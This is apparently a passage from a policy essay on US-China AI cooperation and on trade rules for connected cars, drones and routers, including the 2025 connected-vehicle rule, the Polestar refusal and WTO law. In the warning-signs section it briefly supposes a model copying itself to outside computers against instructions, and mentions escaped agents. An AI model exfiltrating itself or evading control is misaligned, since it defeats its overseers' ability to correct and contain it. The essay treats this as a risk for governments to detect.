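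The technical exchange that MacCarthy and Schonander propose would add regular meetings between experts. The experts would discuss models that help with cyberattacks or with making biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and unreliable systems that could damage critical infrastructure. They would compare methods for testing models before release and for keeping them under control. They wouldn't negotiate red lines, put pressure on China's open-source developers or discuss giving Chinese institutions access to the strongest American models. Bessent's description of the official dialogue on November 10 was similar. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

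Other specialists find this too timid. Triolo thinks the governments could draw red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and autonomous military escalation. McGuire would seek agreements that constrain China's AI development in return for modest constraints on American abilities. MacCarthy and Schonander answer that red lines require a minimum of trust that doesn't exist yet. They are probably right about the next few meetings. But their own proposal carries some risk, because someone could use a detailed test for dangerous skills to train a model in those skills. Experts could limit this risk by sharing how they design a test while keeping the most hazardous questions secret.

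Wagman's proposal, shared warning signs with brakes, goes furthest of the four. Under such a scheme, the governments would agree in advance on which observations should worry them both and what each would do if one appeared. A sign might be a model that copies itself to outside computers against instructions, and the brake might be a halt to training its successor until both countries had studied the case. Agreeing beforehand helps because neither government yet knows whose laboratory will produce the first sign. It also gives each government a point at which it expects the other to hold back, which the game requires.

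The difficulty is detecting the sign that would trigger the brake. If the governments had chosen a doubling in the pace of AI progress as that sign, METR's estimate for Anthropic would arguably have triggered the brake this autumn. China would have had to trust METR's estimate, and the United States might have had no comparable report on a Chinese laboratory. A company that expected a halt would also have a reason not to look for the sign. The brake therefore depends on verification in a way that the other three designs don't, so it would make sense to begin with signs that outsiders can see, such as an attack by escaped agents.

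### The case against a deal

Some critics think any binding agreement would be a mistake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects that by the time both governments fear superintelligence, they will also believe that a country that falls a few months behind might never catch up. Either could then break an agreement and win before the other responded, and both would know this. He wants the United States to build a clear lead before offering China terms.

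This argument corresponds to the version of the game in which racing alone is worth 5 and detection comes too late to matter. It is a serious argument, and the draft treaty that leaves all the chips in place is vulnerable to it. The argument is weaker if a hurried developer might lose control of its own system, because winning the race would then be worth much less. It also assumes that the United States can build a large lead and that China would not react while it did so.

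Other opponents doubt that China would keep its commitments. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons in its final report of 2021 because it saw no way to verify one and expected Russian and Chinese commitments to be empty. However, it also recommended asking both countries to affirm that only people may authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and China did so three years later.

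Both sides of this argument can cite the pledge that Xi and President Obama made in September 2015 not to steal trade secrets by hacking. In 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer intrusions by Chinese groups. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge, so other pressures must explain part of it. By late 2018 a senior National Security Agency official was saying that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement, which Beijing denied. The two governments had never settled what evidence would count as a breach or who would examine it.

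## What happens to trade in products with AI inside?

Without an agreement, each government tends to shut out the other country's connected products or make companies rebuild them for its own market. The clearest case is the January 2025 American rule on connected vehicles. Whether a car can be sold under the rule depends mostly on who supplied its software and who controls its maker. The rule will keep Polestar, a Swedish brand with a Chinese owner, from selling new models in the United States. A company can apply for a licence by showing that it has reduced the danger, which is the closest American law comes to a trust architecture for cars. But officials don't publish their decisions, so other companies can't learn what would be enough to get a licence.

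### What the American rule covers

The rule covers a car's links to the outside world and its ability to drive itself. The current text, eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), defines a "vehicle connectivity system" as hardware or software that directly enables radio communication above 450 megahertz, which includes mobile data, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An "automated driving system" must be able to do all the driving for a sustained period. This definition excludes systems that steer while the driver supervises, although they are far more common and may also contain a neural network trained in China.

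From model year 2027, companies may not import or sell cars whose covered software comes from a company under Chinese or Russian control. The ban on importing connectivity hardware from such companies generally starts with model year 2030. Chinese-controlled carmakers may not sell connected cars at all from model year 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule doesn't apply to cars already on the road. The rule also exempts vehicles over 10,000 pounds, so it wouldn't stop an American city from buying the Chinese buses that worried Oslo.

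The rule treats any company organised under Chinese law as Chinese, including an American carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai. An employee's citizenship doesn't matter by itself. A Chinese engineer can write modem software for a carmaker in Detroit, but if she transfers to the Shanghai subsidiary, the company can't put the code she writes there in cars for the American market.

Components that suppliers finished before March 17, 2026 are exempt, as long as no Chinese-controlled company alters them afterwards. This saves carmakers from rewriting a lot of old code, but it also discourages repairs, because a component loses its exemption if its Chinese supplier fixes a security flaw in it. Someone who knows the code less well has to fix it instead.

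The carmaker must send the Bureau a declaration at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. An authorised person certifies, under criminal penalties for lying, that the covered software doesn't come from a Chinese- or Russian-controlled company and that the carmaker has investigated its suppliers. The carmaker also keeps supporting records, such as a list of software components and their suppliers. The Bureau may check a declaration but doesn't have to. A software update doesn't by itself require a new declaration. The procedure could expose a hidden Chinese supplier, but it wouldn't reveal a dangerous flaw in an American supplier's code.

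A company that can't truthfully make the declaration can apply for a licence (a "specific authorization"). It has to explain how it would limit the Chinese government's access to the product and influence over its design, and which security standards it follows. The Bureau considers the danger of data theft and remote control, and whether it or a third party can validate those standards. It can require audits as a condition and can withdraw the licence at any time.

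In June 2026 the Bureau created an Approved Supplier Registry, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Updates Connected Vehicle Rule Authorizations*. A supplier can ask the Bureau to list a particular product, and if the Bureau agrees, carmakers can use that product without a licence of their own. The Bureau may first require an agreement on how the supplier will reduce the risk. In principle, even a Chinese modem could qualify. ArentFox Schiff points out that the registry's value depends on how willing officials are to add anyone to it, and Chinese-controlled carmakers generally can't rely on it.

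### Ford, Volvo and Polestar

Ford builds the Lincoln Nautilus SUV in China for American buyers. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reports that Ford develops the car's software in the United States but installs it in China, and therefore needs a licence. Requiring one makes some sense for security, because whoever installs the software could swap the files. But Ford could take a digital fingerprint of the software in each car on arrival and compare it with that of the version its engineers wrote. That would catch a simple substitution, though not a rigged component that reports a false fingerprint.

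Ford expects to start importing the 2027 Nautilus in January. On December 1, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still described the licence as something Ford had requested. The rule may eventually matter less to the Nautilus, since Ford plans to stop importing it from China, according to *Ford Will Stop Importing Lincoln's Best-Seller From China* (Carscoops, 2026). General Motors is moving production of its Buick Envision from China to Kansas in 2028 and has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027.

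Volvo Cars and Polestar both needed licences because the Chinese group Geely owns most of each company. Volvo received its licence in May 2026, after what it called "constructive discussions" about its governance, technology and data security. The Commerce Department refused Polestar a licence in June. Yet the Polestar 3 shares its software, much of its hardware and a South Carolina production line with the Volvo EX90, according to Carscoops' *Polestar Tells Dealers It Still Doesn't Know Why It Was Banned* (2026). Polestar had been willing to discuss data storage, data access, audits and independent cybersecurity assessments. It says officials had told it they were preparing to approve its application.

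If the cars are that similar, the difference probably lies in the companies. Mannes and Shepardson report in *US cranks up pressure on China EVs with Polestar ban* that Polestar has needed repeated injections of capital from Geely and Geely's chairman. That dependence might make it harder for Polestar to resist their instructions. This is only a guess at the reason for the refusal, because the Commerce Department hasn't explained it. The rule requires a written decision with reasons on every appeal, but Polestar decided not to appeal. It may have thought an appeal was hopeless, because the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau would have decided it.

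The refusal costs Polestar relatively little. The United States provided only 6% of its sales in the first quarter of 2026, and Transport Topics' *Chinese tech rule blocks future Polestar U.S. models* cites an estimate that about $250 million of revenue in 2027 is at risk, or 5% of the group's sales. The effect on other companies could be larger. Chinese audit firms opened their files because doing so kept their clients on American stock exchanges, but Polestar's case gives other Chinese-owned carmakers little reason to believe that offering audits will let them sell cars in the United States.

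### The bill before the House

Congress may soon replace much of the rule with a stricter law. Sponsors from both parties announced on December 2, 2026, that they had agreed on the Connected Vehicle Security Act, H.R. 8730. EconoTimes' *Teamsters Endorse Connected-Vehicle Security Bill With House Review Possible* (2026) describes the latest House text.

| | Rule of January 2025 | House bill, December 2026 |
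|---|---|---|
| Countries | China and Russia | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea |
| Cars and software | Model year 2027 | Cars from January 1, 2027; software from model year 2027 |
| Hardware | Generally model year 2030 | January 1, 2030 |
| Duration | Until the Bureau changes it | 15 years, with possible five-year extensions |

The civil penalty would be $1.5 million or five times the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A dealer who illegally sold one $40,000 car could owe $1.5 million. The penalty for a $10 million shipment would be $50 million.

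Earlier versions of the bill had a strict ownership test. The House bill as introduced would have excluded a manufacturer if Chinese entities held more than 15% of its equity, votes or board seats, according to Congress Docket's *Prohibition on connected vehicles and other transactions*. The Senate's July version added together the stakes of different Chinese owners, according to Li (2026) in *US senators clash over scope of Chinese connected-vehicle ban*. That could have excluded Mercedes-Benz, since the Chinese state carmaker BAIC and Geely's chairman each own nearly 10% of it. ByteDance's 19.9% stake in TikTok's American business satisfied the law on apps, but a stake that size in a carmaker would exceed the 15% limit. The December text refers to a "foreign entity of concern", and EconoTimes doesn't report whether it keeps that limit.

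The bill has strong support. The Senate Commerce Committee approved its version unanimously (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026), although the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, warned that it needed substantial changes. The House had not voted by December 4, but its agenda listed the bill for the week of December 7. Leaders planned to use a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds majority (Stumpf, *America Is Getting Closer To Banning Chinese Cars Until At Least 2042*). The full Senate would still have to approve the bill, as would President Trump, who has invited Chinese carmakers to build cars in America.

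*Connected Vehicle Security Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Bernie Moreno, 2026), an April summary, promised "transparent waiver authorities" so that Congress could oversee exceptions. If the final law includes them, they might improve on the present system by at least letting a company like Polestar find out which safeguards had satisfied officials in other cases.

### A car that has to satisfy both countries

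China is making car connectivity compulsory, while the United States treats it as a danger. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reports that China's industry ministry released a national standard in July requiring cars with driver assistance to support continuous safety monitoring, data recording and remote management. The requirement applies to newly approved models from January 2027, the same month the House bill would start to apply.

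In 2018 the Associated Press reported that more than 200 manufacturers, including Tesla and General Motors, were sending the locations of their electric cars in China, along with dozens of other readings, to government-backed monitoring centres. Chinese law also treats detailed recording of roads by a car's sensors as surveying, which requires a licence that foreign companies can't hold, so foreign carmakers work with Chinese map companies. Added to the storage rules and the registration of updates, this gives Chinese officials a good deal of control over a foreign car's software.

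Suppose an American company wants to sell the same electric SUV, with identical software, in Chicago and Shanghai. To meet the Chinese standard, its Shanghai subsidiary writes a module that reports faults and accepts remote commands. The module runs in the unit that connects the car to the mobile network, so under the American rule the module counts as covered software from a Chinese company. The carmaker can't sell that version in Chicago without a licence. If the company removes the module, it can't get the model approved in China.

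The company could have its engineers in Detroit write the module instead, because the American rule restricts who writes the software, not remote management itself. But if the car drives itself, its driving software may also depend on code from the Chinese map company. At some point it becomes easier to maintain two versions, and from 2030 the company may also need two sets of connectivity hardware. Suppliers told the Commerce Department in 2024 that global teams develop their products together, and asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code".

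A Chinese-controlled company does not have that option. Even if it wrote a separate American version, hired American engineers and used a German modem, the rule would still prohibit the sale unless officials granted a licence.

### Drones, routers and robots

The United States restricts foreign-made drones and routers through the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve radio equipment before companies can sell it. The FCC keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a security risk and won't approve. It added new foreign-made drones and their critical parts in December 2025, and new foreign-made home routers in March 2026. Companies can still sell models that the FCC had already approved, and national security agencies can recommend exceptions.

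These listings also apply to products made outside China. A router from a factory in Taiwan or Germany needs an exception, whoever owns the company. The FCC had to issue a temporary waiver so that makers could keep sending security updates to older routers. Without it, millions of households would have had routers that nobody could patch.

Robots have so far faced less regulation. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into robot imports in September 2025, and members of Congress have proposed keeping Chinese humanoid robots out of government use. In 2025, researchers at the security company Alias Robotics reported that a humanoid robot from the Chinese maker Unitree was sending data about its condition to outside servers every five minutes without telling the user.

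China has responded with restrictions of its own. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, after a security review whose findings it didn't publish. In October 2024 it sanctioned the American drone maker Skydio, which then lost its battery supplier and had to limit customers to one battery per drone. In January 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using cybersecurity software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms. The Skydio case shows why the timing of a ban matters, because a country that bans its rival's finished products may still need the rival's parts.

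### What separation costs

No published estimate isolates the cost of restricting products that contain AI, partly because customs officers don't record which products do. The international classification sorts cars by engine and size and drones mostly by take-off weight, and it puts routers in a category with many other communications devices. A toy drone and a drone that recognises and follows its owner can have the same code.

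Trade figures also leave out much of the business at stake. The United States bought few Chinese cars even before the rule, partly because it had put a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars in 2024. American carmakers build most of the cars they sell in China locally. General Motors and its partners sold about 1.9 million vehicles in China in 2025, and Tesla sold more than 600,000. If China copied the American ownership test, those companies could lose far more than the export statistics suggest.

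Official estimates of the rule's effect are small or missing. When the Commerce Department proposed the rule in 2024, it expected Americans to buy at most about 26,000 fewer cars a year, in a market of around 16 million. The Congressional Budget Office could not determine what the Senate bill would cost companies. Chinese state media emphasise the harm to American firms. For example, *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models* (Ma, 2026) cites analysts who say the curbs disrupt American carmakers' production plans.

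Europe gives a rough sense of the trade that might otherwise exist. Chinese brands took 14.6% of its new-car market in September 2026, according to Stumpf. The same share in America would be about 2.3 million cars a year, worth around $80 billion at $35,000 each. This is closer to an upper limit than a forecast, because it assumes that Americans would buy like Europeans and that Washington would drop its tariffs as well as its security rules. The companies might also build many of the cars in America, and those wouldn't count as imports.

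Economists have modelled much larger separations. In 2021 Diego Cerdeiro and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund estimated that splitting the world into rival technology groups could cost some countries about 5% of their output. Their scenarios included barriers high enough to stop trade in high-technology goods between the groups. In a 2022 working paper for the World Trade Organization, Carlos Góes and Eddy Bekkers divided the whole trading system into an American and a Chinese bloc. They projected a global loss of about 5% by 2040, with the largest losses, up to 12%, in poorer regions.

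Five per cent of world output is more than $5 trillion a year, over ten times the value of the goods the United States and China traded with each other in 2025. The models produce such large losses because they assume that other countries have to choose sides and that companies learn less from foreign technology when they can't buy it. Neither assumption fits a ban on Chinese cars that leaves Europe, Mexico and Canada free to import them. These studies are useful as a warning about where repeated bans could lead, but their results are not estimates of the cost of the car rule.

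### Security or protection

The best argument for a ban is that it works even if inspection fails. Inspectors can't yet show that a neural network has no hidden behaviour, and an update can change a car the day after it passes a test. A ban also limits how many cars a foreign government could reach at once. If Chinese companies sold 2.3 million connected cars a year in America, there would be about 23 million after ten years. An attacker who stopped 1% of those at rush hour would leave 230,000 cars blocking the roads. In 2024, the R Street Institute's *Cybersecurity Score* rated the proposed rule "Cyber Positive" because it would reduce reliance on suppliers from hostile states.

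The sponsors of the House bill also openly want to protect American industry. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Dingell Lead Bipartisan, Bicameral Agreement to Ban Chinese Vehicles* (2026), John Moolenaar calls Chinese cars "rolling data collection devices" but also warns that they would undercut the American market. Debbie Dingell's statement is about subsidies, unfair trade and jobs. Parts makers and several large unions support the bill, according to IANS's *US lawmakers agree on China vehicle curbs* (2026). Chinese subsidies may well justify a response, but the United States can offset them with a tariff without making any claim about spying.

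The 2025 rule would allow a Chinese car with no wireless connection, because it covers only vehicles that communicate by radio. The House bill, as EconoTimes describes it, would ban motor vehicles "primarily designed or manufactured" in China, which seems to include such a car. The bill as introduced also listed airbags and seatbelts as restricted hardware, according to Akin's *Congress Introduces Legislation to Bolster Connected Vehicle Regulatory Regime*. Ordinary safety law covers the danger from defective airbags. So the existing rule looks mainly like a security measure with commercial side effects, while the bill serves both security and commercial aims.

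Some narrower restrictions would remove part of the danger while limiting trade less. The Senate's annual defence bill would keep cars linked to adversary nations off military property, according to Holland & Knight (2026). China imposed much the same restriction on Tesla cars. Such restrictions protect bases from the cars' cameras but do nothing to prevent an attack on ordinary traffic.

### One car under four designs

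An agreement could replace the ownership test with conditions that a Chinese company can meet. Suppose the company wants to sell Chicago drivers the electric car from the earlier examples. The table compares four possible sets of conditions.

| Design | What the company must do | Main danger left | Effect on trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data only | Keep the data in Ohio and close all access from China | Harmful updates | Opens the market to most makers |
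| Domestic software supplier | Let an American company supply the connectivity software and sign updates | Chinese hardware and driving models | Favours large makers |
| Third-party certification | Have a laboratory test important software before cars accept it | Behaviour that the tests miss | Opens the market to any maker that passes |
| Mutual recognition | Get one certificate that both countries accept | A careless or dishonest laboratory in the other country | Saves makers the most money |

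Local data storage would be the easiest condition to introduce, but it doesn't address remote control, one of the American government's two stated fears. Local storage might be enough for a robot vacuum cleaner, which can map a home but can't do much physical damage.

Using an American software supplier would put both data and updates under American control, as the TikTok settlement was meant to do. The cost is mostly fixed, which makes it hard on small companies. If a separate American version costs $200 million a year to develop and maintain, a company that sells 500,000 cars a year pays $400 per car, while one that sells 5,000 pays $40,000. The supplier would need to understand the Chinese brakes and battery well enough to write software that works with them. If Beijing's proposed export controls covered the car's driving model, the carmaker might also need permission to give it to the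 supplier.

Third-party certification would suit small carmakers better, since they would pay for tests instead of a second software team. Washington could build on its licence procedure, which already allows for outside assessments, and its supplier registry, through which it already approves individual products. The Bureau would need to publish the tests and promise that companies that pass may sell their cars. It has not done this for any Chinese-owned maker.

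Mutual recognition would go further, because each government would rely on tests it had not carried out. The United States has been moving the other way. In May 2025 the FCC voted to stop accepting radio tests from laboratories controlled by China's government, though about three quarters of American electronics were tested in China. The two countries also regulate cars differently. China has had mandatory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates since January 2026, and officials approve each model before sale. American carmakers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, which don't include cybersecurity, so there is no American certificate for China to recognise.

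The two governments could still recognise each other's work subject by subject, as their aviation authorities do. They could start with tests that are easy to repeat on a few cars, such as battery fire tests. A record of matching results could then justify accepting more.

Combining the middle two designs seems most practical for cars. One American operator could serve several carmakers, while a separate laboratory tested only the software that affects steering, brakes or outgoing data. This would not remove the risk of hidden behaviour in the driving model. The company could buy that model from a supplier outside China, or leave automated driving out of the cars it sells in America until testing improves.

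China already lets Tesla sell cars on conditions of this kind. They are burdensome, and officials can tighten them for political reasons, but they keep the market open to an American-owned company. Under a reciprocal agreement, Washington would offer Chinese companies similar treatment. In return, Beijing could agree to publish its criteria and let outside experts check how officials apply them.

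### What trade law allows

Under WTO rules, a country normally may not treat one member's goods worse than another's, or treat imports worse than similar domestic goods. A ban on Chinese cars appears to break the first rule, and a ban on all foreign-made routers appears to break the second. But Article XXI of the main treaty on goods lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain situations, including an "emergency in international relations".

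The United States argues that each government decides for itself when this exception applies, but WTO panels disagree. In a 2019 case about Russian restrictions on Ukrainian trade, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. In 2022 another panel rejected America's security defence of its tariffs on steel and aluminium. Washington appealed, but the WTO's appeals body had lacked a quorum since 2019 because the United States had blocked new appointments. The ruling therefore never took effect, and China could expect the same result if it won a case about cars.

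A published certification test that any company can take would be much easier to defend under trade law than a ban based on Chinese ownership. Under the WTO agreement on technical standards, national security is a legitimate aim, but technical rules shouldn't restrict trade more than necessary. The agreement also encourages governments to accept each other's test results.

Bans on forced disclosure of source code could make it harder for governments to inspect products with AI inside. The trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada forbids governments to demand a program's source code, or the algorithms expressed in it, as a condition of import or sale. The ban is meant to stop officials from passing trade secrets to local competitors. Regulators may still demand code for a specific investigation or inspection if they protect it from disclosure. This exception would probably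 cover examining one suspicious update, but not demanding the code of every Mexican-built car before its sale.

The United States and China have no such ban between them, so they could agree to source code reviews that protect trade secrets. In October 2023 the United States also withdrew its support for a ban in the WTO's talks on electronic commerce, saying that it needed room to regulate technology companies. Existing agreements contain little about AI. They protect source code and algorithms, but it isn't clear whether the learned weights of a driving network count as either, and a new agreement would have to settle that.

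### What third countries do

Most other countries have acted on their own, without copying the American ban or waiting for the two powers to agree. In 2024 the European Union responded to the growth of Chinese electric cars with extra duties of up to 35.3%. It based them on its findings about subsidies, which kept the trade dispute separate from the security one. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed powers to restrict high-risk suppliers in critical sectors, so Europe may yet move closer to the American approach.

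Canada agreed in January 2026 to admit 49,000 Chinese-built electric cars a year, less than 3% of its market, at a low tariff. It did this to settle a trade dispute, but the quota also limits how many cars a foreign maker could disable. Some of these cars will presumably cross into the United States. The American rule applies to companies that make or import cars for sale there, so it wouldn't stop a Canadian tourist from driving one to Detroit.

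American rules also affect companies in countries that have made no such choice. The Italian tyre maker Pirelli warned that Washington might ban one of its products because a Chinese company owns a large share of the company. AsiaOne reports that the Italian government then limited how many directors the Chinese shareholder could appoint, and that Pirelli decided to make the product in an American factory.

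In November 2024, Lithuania passed a law that bars companies from China and other countries it considers a threat from remotely controlling solar plants, wind farms and batteries above 100 kilowatts. Owners may keep their Chinese equipment if they remove these companies' remote control over it. A similar rule for cars would let people buy Chinese models but prevent the maker from stopping the cars remotely. Somebody in the buyer's country would then have to deliver the updates and repairs.
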